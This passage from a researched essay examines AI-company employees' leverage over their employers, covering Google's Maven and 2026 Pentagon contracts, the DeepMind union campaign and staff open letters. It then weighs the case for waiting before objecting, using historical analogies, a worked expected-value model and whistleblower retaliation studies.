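Google's employees had most of these advantages in 2018. Maven used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage as part of choosing targets, and Google's involvement became public in March. Leaders at first resisted the letter from about 3,000 employees, and several people resigned before Google conceded in June. Google also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms.

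The Google staff were hard to replace, and there were many of them. Their timing was good because the contract was up for renewal and Google only had to let it lapse. Belfield suggests that they also had the advantage of surprise, because managers and the government saw this as a negotiation between the two of them and were unprepared for a third party. He adds that companies that sell to the public are more exposed to bad publicity than companies such as Palantir, which depend on a few large clients.

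Palantir then took over the work, as Lovely notes. According to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, the US has reportedly used Maven for targeting in its war with Iran. If the protesters wanted to keep AI out of targeting, and not just to end Google's part in the project, they failed. An employee who fears a dangerous model has the same problem, because stopping one company helps only if rivals don't build the model anyway or if the delay itself is useful.

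Staff soon found that they could not keep this up. In August 2018 they learned of Dragonfly, a secret project to build a censored search engine for China, and wrote another open letter. Two of them called relying on employees to organise against each new project "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Google eventually cancelled Dragonfly too. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment, and their protest helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff.

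### Google and the classified contract, 2026

In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, denied that he was compromising to keep pursuing advanced AI. In remarks to Time that Lovely quotes, he cited geopolitical uncertainty, said nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win, and concluded that "we need to work with governments".

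A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

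Much of what is known about the campaign inside Google comes from one participant, Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He organised much of it, resigned when it failed, and harshly criticises several people in his account. He did not see the executives' discussions.

Turner reasoned that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, but might care about losing a few people it could not replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner believed the pledge would oblige Dean to leave if Google accepted the Pentagon's terms, and wanted him to know that colleagues would back him.

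In late February Turner posted a message in an internal channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and he approached them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees signed a petition to Dean. In March Dean and other staff from rival laboratories signed an amicus brief (a submission to a court by outsiders) supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about the company. The 2018 protest over Maven was still affecting negotiations eight years later, because the officials feared that Google might back out again.

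Turner also wrote a 25-page framework that Google could offer the Pentagon in place of its terms. It would have ruled out untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control. The chief scientist would have appointed a seven-seat review body, with two seats for the cloud division, which sells such contracts. The body could have delayed a deal by at most ten days, but Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year if leaders had overruled the body.

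Turner met Dean on 17 March and proposed that he head this body, but Dean did not take up the proposal. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. According to Turner, they referred him to members of their teams, who told him to expect no answer for months, and he never received an evaluation. He acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason he did not know about. Meanwhile, senior managers had kept assuring him that Google would not accept the Pentagon's terms.

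In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. Nolan reports that the contract describes the technology as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that legal experts found nothing in it that binds the Pentagon to those limits. According to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, Google has no right to control or veto how the government uses its models. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the terms as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the government's way. He thought OpenAI's contract was somewhat stricter, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of it.

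Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Turner says Hassabis maintained that the company's principles had not changed, and that Google asks whether the benefits of a use substantially outweigh the harms. Turner objects that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses on a classified network because it will never see those uses.

Dean stayed at Google after the signing and left in August 2026. No public statement connects his departure with the contract. It is debatable whether staying broke his pledge, because the contract permits uses that the pledge forbids but does not commission any weapon. Turner infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean never threatened to resign, and thinks Dean could have stopped the deal. That inference is weak, because Turner himself accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework, and Google might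 have preferred losing its chief scientist to risking the treatment Anthropic received.

### What had changed in eight years

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified contract, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff opposed | One project using drone footage | Any lawful use of a general-purpose model |
| Signatures | About 3,000 | About 250 to Dean, then over 600 to Pichai |
| Decision | Whether to renew | Whether to sign |
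| Rivals | Palantir took over the work | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms |
| Known price of refusing | The contract | Possibly the treatment Anthropic received |
| Organising inside Google | Mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed the network and many of the lists |

The risk of refusing the Pentagon had grown most. In 2018, Google gave up one contract. In 2026, it had just watched the government try to cut a competitor off from every defence contractor, and failing to agree with the Pentagon could now harm it far more than failing to agree with its staff. Google could also say that nearly all its other rivals had agreed.

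Google had also prepared for employee objections. Laura Nolan said the company learned from Maven to restrict internal communication. In 2024 it fired employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) puts the number fired at 28, while Lovely puts it at 50. In 2025 Google removed its weapons ban, which would have been the basis for the most awkward objection to this contract a year later.

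Employees' leverage also depended on the product. Engineers who disliked Maven could refuse to work on it. By 2026 the Pentagon was buying Gemini, which thousands of people improve for all its users, so an engineer could not withhold work from the military without withholding it from everyone else.

We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences was decisive, but two other companies provide some evidence. Anthropic's leaders wanted to refuse, and the company did so despite facing the government's threats directly, so pressure alone did not determine the outcome. OpenAI signed, then faced dissent from staff, a customer boycott and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Protest could therefore still influence an AI company in 2026, at least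 when customers joined in. Google's contract drew much less public attention.

### Are successes becoming rarer?

Abdalla argues that this is a general trend. He searched an archive of American newspapers for stories about employees of Google and Microsoft, up to 22 March 2025, and found 11,859 articles. Two people screened these by title and then read the rest, leaving 154 that reported protests or other actions. From these they identified 153 separate actions. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 per cent, and lawsuits 16 per cent. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined.

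He writes that successes such as the end of Maven have become "increasingly infrequent", partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they cannot cancel under pressure from workers. This may well be right, but his data record only what employees did, not whether they got what they wanted. Even the decline in actions is uncertain, since editors may have lost interest in a story that was new in 2018. Only about 40 per cent of the entries in a separate database of collective action in technology also appear in his.

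He also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to rank them by risk and impact. The actions they ranked as riskier also tended to rank higher on impact, with a correlation of 0.58 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They thought resigning in protest was much more effective than resigning quietly and only slightly riskier. Only five people completed the full ranking, and they were reporting impressions, but their view fits the economists' definition, since an action that does the company little harm will rarely change its decision.

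### From petitions to a union

DeepMind's London staff drew a similar conclusion. One told The National that hundreds had signed petitions that leaders ignored, and that the communications team gave "non-answers" to questions at company meetings. In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition. Only union members were counted, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff think. The organisers want Google to restore its ban on weapons and surveillance work, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

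Talks with Google about voluntary recognition failed. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing an article in WIRED, reports that on 12 November the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that resolves such disputes. They asked it to confirm that they have enough support for a ballot, the result of which would legally bind Google. Google said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith. On 1 December Steinhorn said a vote covering about 1,200 people was coming soon.

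Even if Google recognises the union, bargaining might not cover the issue that started the campaign. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions, and Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers want to confine bargaining to holiday pay and hours. The organisers' best option may be to seek a right to refuse projects. Because that right concerns each person's own work, they could present it as a working condition much more easily than a demand that Google cancel a contract. Another union, Prospect, won access to about 7,000 of Google's British staff in November, but UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees* reports that the agreement excludes DeepMind and allows only meetings and recruitment.

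The staff have also discussed "research strikes", in which they would keep making minor updates but hold back work likely to improve Gemini significantly. In one description of the plan, quoted by Lovely, strikers would avoid detection. A hidden strike would slow Google down but would be a poor way to bargain, because managers can't offer concessions to end a strike they don't know about. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who helped organise at DeepMind and resigned in October over its military work, thinks petitions were not enough. "We should have stopped working," she says in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*.

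Liguori did win a concession by revealing that her contract barred her for life from disparaging Google. The company then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and dropped the part about former employees from new contracts, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. Current staff want the clause removed from their contracts too. Google gave way on a point that was embarrassing to defend and easy to give up, but it kept the Pentagon contract.

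### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, 1,224 staff of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", the largest joint statement by AI employees that year. They called on the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but asked nothing of their own employers. They wanted only the means to slow down later, though Clubic describes the statement as a demand for a collective slowdown.

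OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. By one count, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and DeepMind. The blogger thezvi reproduced the count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

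The wording helps explain the support, because an employee could sign without believing that a slowdown was needed yet or that AI might kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Thezvi agreed that it was ambiguous, but thought it was as plain as it could be without losing signatures.

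The letter is weak evidence of how much leverage employees have, because no employer had to give anything up. It is better evidence of what insiders believe. It is also useful to them later, because an employee who worries about the pace of development now knows that more than a thousand colleagues, including several of the people in charge, have expressed the same worry under their own names.

### How coalitions hold or split

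In the earlier example, losing all thirty engineers would cost the company $60 million, more than the $50 million contract is worth. But the company can offer ten of them $500,000 each to stay. That costs $5 million, and losing the other twenty costs $40 million, so the company now does better by keeping the contract. The twenty can work this out too. Since their leaving would no longer stop the contract, some of them will decide to stay, which lowers the company's costs further.

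Google has done something similar before. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from the company because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. According to a New York Times report that Lovely quotes, Google raised the pay and stock awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Turner built his campaign around one person, Dean, because he thought Pichai could break up a group of senior employees by offering a few of them large retention bonuses, after which nobody would know who was still willing to leave. Dean's departure alone might have crippled Gemini. But the plan then depended entirely on what Dean chose to do.

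A coalition is less fragile if it can lose some members and still succeed. Suppose each person has an 80 per cent chance of standing firm, independently of the others. A plan that relies on one irreplaceable person works 80 per cent of the time. A plan that needs all ten members of a group works 11 per cent of the time, but one that needs any seven of the ten works 88 per cent of the time. Colleagues watch one another, so one defection makes the next more likely and the true figure for the group is probably lower. Organisers should still recruit well beyond the number they need, and find out privately who is committed before they make a threat. A recognised union also helps, because the company has to negotiate with representatives and cannot settle the matter with one member at a time.

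The evaluator needs a much smaller coalition. Three colleagues who have checked the logs could also sign the test report before it goes to the manager. A manager who wants to keep the release date can reassign one evaluator, but reassigning all four signers in the same month would make other people ask why.

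## Prospective resistance: the argument for waiting

The evaluator could keep quiet about the failed safeguard and plan to fight in nine months, when the company decides whether to deploy the much more capable model. This would be prospective resistance, which means staying in the job and holding back now while planning to resist a later, more important decision. Its claimed value depends entirely on the later act, because an employee who never follows through has only helped with the project.

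The term "prospective resistance" has no settled definition, and the argument for waiting is older than the term. A related idea in philosophy concerns resistance in the present. *Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within* (Bocchiola and Ceva, 2021) describes whistleblowing as resistance from inside an institution. Unlike a whistleblower, a prospective resister has not yet disclosed anything.

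Unlike an employee who is merely silent, a prospective resister can name the later decision they are waiting for and say what they will do when it comes.

Slow persuasion differs from waiting because the employee is already acting. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) borrows the term "soft resistance" from Wong, who used it for user-experience professionals trying to change their companies through everyday work. AI ethics staff do something similar when they argue for their values in terms that appeal to the business. Outsiders may find this feeble even though colleagues think it radical. Unlike a plan to resist later, it can be judged after a year by whether it has changed a launch procedure.

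Prospective resistance also differs from sabotage, because the resister does the work honestly until the decision arrives, though they may conceal what they intend to do then. *Dirty Hands as a Weapon of the Weak* notes that everyday resistance by people without power often involves subterfuge, deception and hypocrisy. The hidden research strikes that DeepMind staff discussed would fit that description.

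### The effectiveness trap

James C. Thomson coined the best-known name for the argument for waiting, and he meant it as a criticism. He was an East Asia specialist who, according to the Overseas Press Club, assisted three senior State Department officials in turn from 1961 and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff. After he left for Harvard, Thomson asked in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) how able men with high ideals had taken the United States into the Vietnam War, and what had happened to the doubters among them.

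Part of his answer was the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset is a reputation for being effective, which Thomson called a mysterious combination of training, style and connections. Colleagues can ruin that reputation by whispering that an official is "beginning to lose his effectiveness". In a room with the Secretary of State or the President, officials therefore feel an overwhelming temptation to give way on the current issue so that they can be effective on later ones. The trap also discourages them from resigning in protest, because they would lose even a marginal chance of preventing something bad.

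Thomson saw this in some of the most senior officials as well as in young people with careers to make. The senior men's wealth and place in history were secure, but they kept silent because they did not want to lose their connection with power.

Officials who did speak had a different problem, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters. When George Ball, an Under Secretary of State, began to express doubts, his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate and periodically asked him to state his case. Ball, Thomson assumed, felt he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues felt they had given the case against escalation a full hearing. They then went ahead with the escalation. Thomson admitted that he had himself enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove".

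The White House also used doubters to defend the war, because they were good at talking to other doubters. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had misgivings about the war, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for it. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* in 1965, and he fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title. An official who stays in order to be effective later may help advance the policy they oppose in the meantime.

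None of this would have mattered much if the doubters had used their influence when it counted. Thomson thought the last and most important chance to get out of Vietnam came in the summer of 1964, when President Johnson asked his chief advisers for as wide a range of options as possible. They converged on bombing North Vietnam and listed two alternatives that nobody could take seriously, which Thomson summarised as blowing up the world and running away. It is hard to think of a better time to raise private doubts, but Thomson does not say how many of the advisers had doubts that they were saving for later.

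The essay is one insider's recollection, and it cannot show that earlier objections would have worked. Ball objected repeatedly and the war still grew, although Thomson acknowledged that things might have worsened faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner.

Some restraint is still rational. Executives have limited time and patience, and if an employee objects to a change of office software as fiercely as to a failed safety test, they will stop listening to both complaints. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, accepts that it is not always rational to say what you think immediately, even though he blames the failure of his campaign against Google's Pentagon contract partly on senior people who held back. He argues that saving political capital can explain why someone avoids a public statement that would use it up, but not why they refuse private help that would use none.

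Turner had in mind the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a nonprofit whose steering committee is chaired by Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons. By Turner's account, its leaders said at a conference in February 2026 that they intended to poll members, if time allowed, on a statement supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. They held no poll and made no statement, and his later requests for introductions to decision-makers at Google were unsuccessful. Making an introduction takes little effort, though it does mean vouching for somebody. Turner's distinction is still useful to the evaluator, who could save a confrontation for later while keeping the test logs, answering colleagues' questions honestly and mentioning the result to the release team.

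### Five premises

Waiting is the better choice only if five things are true.

1. Objecting now spends political capital, meaning goodwill and credibility inside the company.
2. A more important decision is coming.
3. The employee will still have leverage when it comes.
4. The employee will recognise it.
5. The employee will then act.

The five premises are not necessarily likely to all be true, even if each one is likely. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 per cent.

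### Does an objection spend capital or build it?

People who give unwelcome advice are sometimes punished for it. An article in Philosophy News describes interviews with US civil servants who had given sound legal advice or assessed spending requests as they always had. Some political appointees in the Trump administration accused them of disloyalty or took away their usual duties. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban imagines a government lawyer who fears that speaking openly in meetings would only lead to exclusion from later ones, and who therefore plays along and hopes to soften the worst proposals in private.

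In 1958 the psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed that members of a group earn "idiosyncrasy credit" by being competent and doing what the group expects, and can then occasionally depart from those expectations without losing their standing. For a newcomer, this probably favours waiting. But a group expects different things of different members. The company employs the evaluator to report failed tests, so the evaluator is unlikely to earn credit by keeping quiet about one.

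Later research on what psychologists call employee voice suggests that the penalty for speaking up depends on how people do it. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris compared employees who challenged their organisation's practices with employees who spoke in support of them. Managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less willing to endorse their ideas. In *The Social Consequences of Voice* (2018), Elizabeth McClean and colleagues found that men who proposed improvements gained more status among their teammates than men who pointed out problems or women who proposed improvements.

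These findings support the first premise when the objection is blunt. However, they concern ordinary workplace suggestions and provide little evidence about what happens when a warning later turns out to be right. They also leave an objector some choice of wording. Saying "This release is reckless" challenges the company. An evaluator who believes that can instead say, "We promised a working safeguard, this one failed, and here is a repair that takes three weeks," thereby asking the company to keep to its own practice and proposing an improvement.

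An objection can also increase other people's influence. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) drew on interviews with a dozen employees of several AI companies, six of whom said that some workers were now urging top executives to pause development. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote. Coxon gave up whatever influence he had inside the company, but he made it easier for people who stayed to say the same thing. He was not the only cause, since the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had already alarmed many of them.

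Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks that outside pressure and loud objections from staff have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He gives two reasons: many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. He may overstate the record, because he is arguing for more such pressure and successes are easier to remember than complaints that failed. Still, his second reason explains why a manager might treat an employee better, rather than worse, after they object.

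An early objection clearly increases the risk for an employee who plans to disclose something anonymously. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* calls it a classic mistake to complain internally and then blow the whistle, because the company can easily guess that the same person did both. Such an employee therefore has a real reason to stay quiet now or let a colleague raise the problem. But someone who plans to argue openly before the board has reason to object now. In nine months, the evaluator's best evidence that the company's safeguards are unreliable will be this month's failed test, and the first director to speak may ask why nobody heard about it at the time.

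### A bigger decision, and the power to affect it

Bigger decisions are probably coming. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources, according to *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026). Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. An employee who expects to face a graver choice next year therefore has some basis for that belief.

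But the same debate makes it hard to say when the more serious decision will come. If that decision is whether to train the next model at all, someone may make it months before the deployment meeting the evaluator is waiting for.

An earlier decision can also lead to the later one that the employee is waiting to oppose. Thomson described how the United States sent ground troops to Vietnam, then needed more air power to protect them, and then more ground troops to protect those already there. If the evaluator's company ships a model with a broken safeguard and nothing visibly goes wrong, the people who want to ship the next one in the same state will have a precedent. So staying silent now may increase the harm the employee hopes to prevent later.

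Executives may be harder to persuade by then, too. Thomson thought that people who take part in a decision acquire a personal stake in it, which grows with each related decision. One can talk a self-confident person out of the first step, but by the fifth, changing their mind means admitting that they were wrong four times. An objector who stayed silent about the first four steps to save their strength for the fifth therefore faces a harder argument than the ones they avoided.

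An employee's future leverage is just as uncertain. Staying may bring promotion and trust, but the employee may also lose leverage as employers become better prepared or as automation advances. Automation could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten. Observers disagree about how much a few safety staff could do at a company that is rushing. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, is fairly hopeful, but a commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*, replied that Shlegeris far overestimates the influence and resources such people would have.

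Google's recent history contains evidence for both views. In February 2026 the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg, quoted by Turner, saw records that refer to an internal ethics review before the decision. So insiders could apparently still stop a particular project, but about ten weeks later they could not stop a much larger contract. An employee who holds back until the most important decision will be objecting when the employer is least willing to give way.

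### Recognising the moment, and acting on it

An employee who plans to object to a particular decision can sometimes tell when it is coming, because a launch has a date and a contract needs a signature. But a decision seldom looks like the final one to people who hope for a better outcome. In January 1965 Thomson took a very senior official aside at a dinner and said he was worried about plans to bomb North Vietnam. The official told him not to worry, because a neutralist government would soon take power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave. After the bombing had begun, Thomson and others kept going by telling themselves that there would surely be a peace conference within six months.

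People's standards also change while they wait. Luban's imaginary lawyer finds that radical measures seem less radical with time, partly because the people at the table take cues from one another. Then the lawyer's boss calls and offers a chance to help draft a major law, keep the extremists from writing the text, and work in the same room as the leader. Luban modelled the scene on the drafting of the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped German Jews of their citizenship. The lawyer may not recognize this as the moment to refuse, because it looks like the influence they have been waiting for.

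The philosopher Hannah Arendt concluded from such cases that people should leave, and warned that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil". Luban, who studied two lawyers who stayed in the Third Reich, finds her position too stark and too simple. But someone who rejects her conclusion can still take her warning about forgetting seriously.

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make modern AI possible, describes a milder version in himself. In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) writes that he fell into motivated reasoning so that he could keep doing the work he loved. He told himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out. His story supports his current call for employees to leave, but few people volunteer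 that they fooled themselves for years. A defender of waiting could point out that he did eventually recognise the moment, although it took a product that startled the world.

Recognising the right moment to object does not help if the employee then stays silent. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a common sequence in which an employee objects to a task, the employer says it is their job, the employee objects again, and the employer threatens to dismiss them. That threat may be enough to stop someone with a mortgage or a family from objecting further. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote when he resigned in February 2026 that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he did not say exactly why he was leaving.

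Some people do act. Turner resigned with no other job to go to, but he had practiced objecting during months of campaigning. A more useful figure would be how often people who have said nothing for months then take a stand. We can't learn this from public cases, because an employee who waits for the right moment and lets it pass leaves no record.

Employees who plan to object later can make themselves more likely to follow through by telling others about their views or plans now. Many people who join AI companies to make them safer privately think the race between the companies is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. Bagiński and Buteau, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, argue that these people should say so openly. An evaluator who has done that, or who has promised a colleague to object at a particular meeting, will find it more embarrassing to stay silent.

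### The option value of waiting

An employee who doubts some of the five premises can still have a good reason to wait, because they may soon learn more. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value." Waiting keeps the choice open because an employee who stays silent now can still object later, whereas an objection cannot be taken back.

Suppose the evaluator thinks a broken safeguard and a faulty test are equally likely. In invented units, reporting a real fault to the board is worth 10, and reporting a false alarm is worth −6 because it damages the evaluator's credibility and wastes time. Reporting today is therefore worth half of 10 minus half of 6, or 2. If a second test in two weeks will settle the question, the evaluator can wait and report only a real fault. Waiting is then worth half of 10, or 5, which is 3 more than reporting today.

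This assumes that the board can do as much in two weeks as it can today. If the company will release the model for public download next week, an objection after the test is worth nothing, so waiting scores 0. Between these extremes, waiting is the better choice as long as the late objection keeps more than 4 of its 10 units of value. Option value is therefore high when information is coming soon and the company can still change its plans, and low when the company is about to do something it cannot undo.

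The information must also be on its way already. An employee who expects things to be clearer by spring must be able to name the test or report that will make them clearer. Sometimes silence prevents the information from arriving, because colleagues won't repeat a failed test if they don't know it failed. The evaluator who wants to learn more may have to tell a manager first.

This reasoning is best known as an argument for delaying projects, rather than objections to them. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty is a reason to hold off on development that would permanently alter a natural area. A developer can build next year on land left wild this year, but cannot restore the land after building. Similarly, an AI company can release a model later, but may be unable to recall it once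 it is released. Option value is usually a better reason to delay the release than to stay silent, and an employee who spoke up would be asking for that delay.

Option value therefore gives the evaluator little reason to keep waiting after the repeat test, because most of what they would learn about this safeguard after the release would come from people attacking it.

### An illustrative model

The example below uses invented numbers only to illustrate the trade-off between the two decisions and show which assumptions matter.

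| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Harm at stake in the present release | 10 |
| p1 | Chance that objecting now averts it | 0.05 |
| H2 | Harm at stake in the later decision | 100 |
| p2 | Chance that objecting then averts it | 0.1 |
| c | Chance that the later decision arises | 0.5 |
| s | Chance of still having leverage then | 0.8 after silence, 0.5 after speaking |
| a | Chance of acting then | 0.9 in both cases |

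An employee who waits averts no harm at the present decision. At the later decision, the expected harm averted is c × p2 × H2 × s × a = 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 3.6 units.

An employee who speaks now averts p1 × H1, or 0.5 units, on average. They may also object to the later decision with less leverage, which averts another 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 units on average. The total is 2.75 units, which is less than waiting averts.

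In general, waiting wins only if

c × p2 × H2 × (s × a if silent now − s × a if one spoke now) > p1 × H1

The left side is what the employee gains at the later decision by having kept quiet, and the right side is what they give up at the present one. Multiplying the later harm by ten does not by itself justify waiting, because an employee who speaks now might avert that harm too. The case for waiting also depends on how much staying quiet now would improve the employee's chance of averting the later harm.

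Fairly small changes reverse the result.

| Change to the assumptions | Waiting | Speaking now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.60 | 2.75 |
| Silent employee's chance of acting falls to 0.4 | 1.60 | 2.75 |
| Both employees' chance of acting falls to 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Speaking reduces leverage only to 0.7 | 3.60 | 3.65 |
| Objecting now has a 0.15 chance of working | 3.60 | 3.75 |
| Later decision has only a 0.15 chance of arising | 1.08 | 1.18 |

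Waiting stops being the better choice if the silent employee's chance of acting later falls below about 0.69 while the chance for an employee who spoke stays the same. If both chances fall, waiting remains slightly better even at 0.4. The worry is therefore that months of silence may make a particular person more timid than they would have been if they had spoken, rather than that people are timid in general. The examples of Thomson's officials and Luban's lawyer both suggest that this can happen.

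The model can also score options between silence and a full objection. Suppose the evaluator reports the failed test to a manager in neutral language and does nothing more. This has only a 3 per cent chance of changing the release, but it uses up little goodwill, so the chance of having leverage later is 75 per cent. The score is 0.3 plus 3.375, or about 3.68, which is slightly better than either waiting or speaking out. The margin is too small to mean much, but an employee who compares only the two extremes may miss the best choice.

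Repeating the calculation leads back to Thomson's trap. When the later decision arrives, the employee can look ahead to a still larger one, put in similar numbers and again conclude that they should wait. But they may lose their leverage in the meantime. If they have an 80 per cent chance of keeping it through each wait, they have a 41 per cent chance of still having it after four. The correct method is to reason backwards from the last decision at which an objection could work, when there is nothing left to wait for. However, employees rarely know which decision that is.

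### What the model leaves out

The model adds up harms without regard to who suffers them. If attackers use the first AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, a better decision about the second does not help the patients. They have not agreed to bear a risk so that an employee can be more persuasive next year. Someone who thinks people have a right to a warning, or to protection from a danger others know about, will not let a larger expected benefit elsewhere override that right.

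The comparison also omits the employee's duties. Colleagues assume that an evaluator's silence means the tests went well and make decisions accordingly, so an evaluator who withholds a bad result breaches a duty even if waiting scores higher. A marketing employee who overheard the result at lunch has no such duty and can more reasonably weigh objecting now against objecting later.

Other people's reactions could change all of these numbers. If ten evaluators each decide to save their influence, managers hear no objections and conclude that the evaluators are content. One person speaking up might persuade the other nine to join, as Coxon's resignation encouraged people at several companies, and the chance of success would then be far above 5 per cent. Reactions can also favour waiting, because an early protest may prompt the company to restrict who sees test results, which would weaken everyone's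 position at the later decision.

Finally, the employee has to supply the numbers, and the ones that favour waiting are guesses about the future that nobody can check today. If the evaluator estimates the later harm at 100 units, waiting comes out well ahead. At 30, with everything else the same, speaking now comes out ahead by 1.18 to 1.08. The evaluator also has a financial reason to prefer the higher estimate, because their shares will vest if they wait four months, so they would do well to get an estimate from someone who owns no shares.

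## What happens to people who report, and what the law protects

An employee deciding whether to wait has to estimate how much speaking up could harm them. Some evidence comes from studies of people who reported wrongdoing in other industries. Very little of it concerns AI, and the easiest cases to study tend to be those that went badly.

### Thirty whistleblowers

For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) chose 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They gave a range where they could not establish a fact. Retaliation is reported in 57 to 67 per cent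 of cases because 17 people certainly suffered it and the evidence on three more was unclear.

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, at 27 to 37 per cent, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of about half, made little difference to roughly a third, and helped a few, such as the campaigner Erin Brockovich.

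Half of the 30 first reported to someone inside the organisation, and half went straight to an outsider. By their last report, at least 83 per cent had reported to an outsider. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and most still worked for the organisation at the time. A year may have been soon enough in those cases, because the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. The evaluator with the failed safeguard has six weeks before the release, so taking two months to decide would be too late.

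At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, but many also had other motives. At least a third held a grudge, and 27 per cent had a financial incentive. People prefer to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and looked at colleagues who had stayed silent. At least 40 per cent of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and about as many doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

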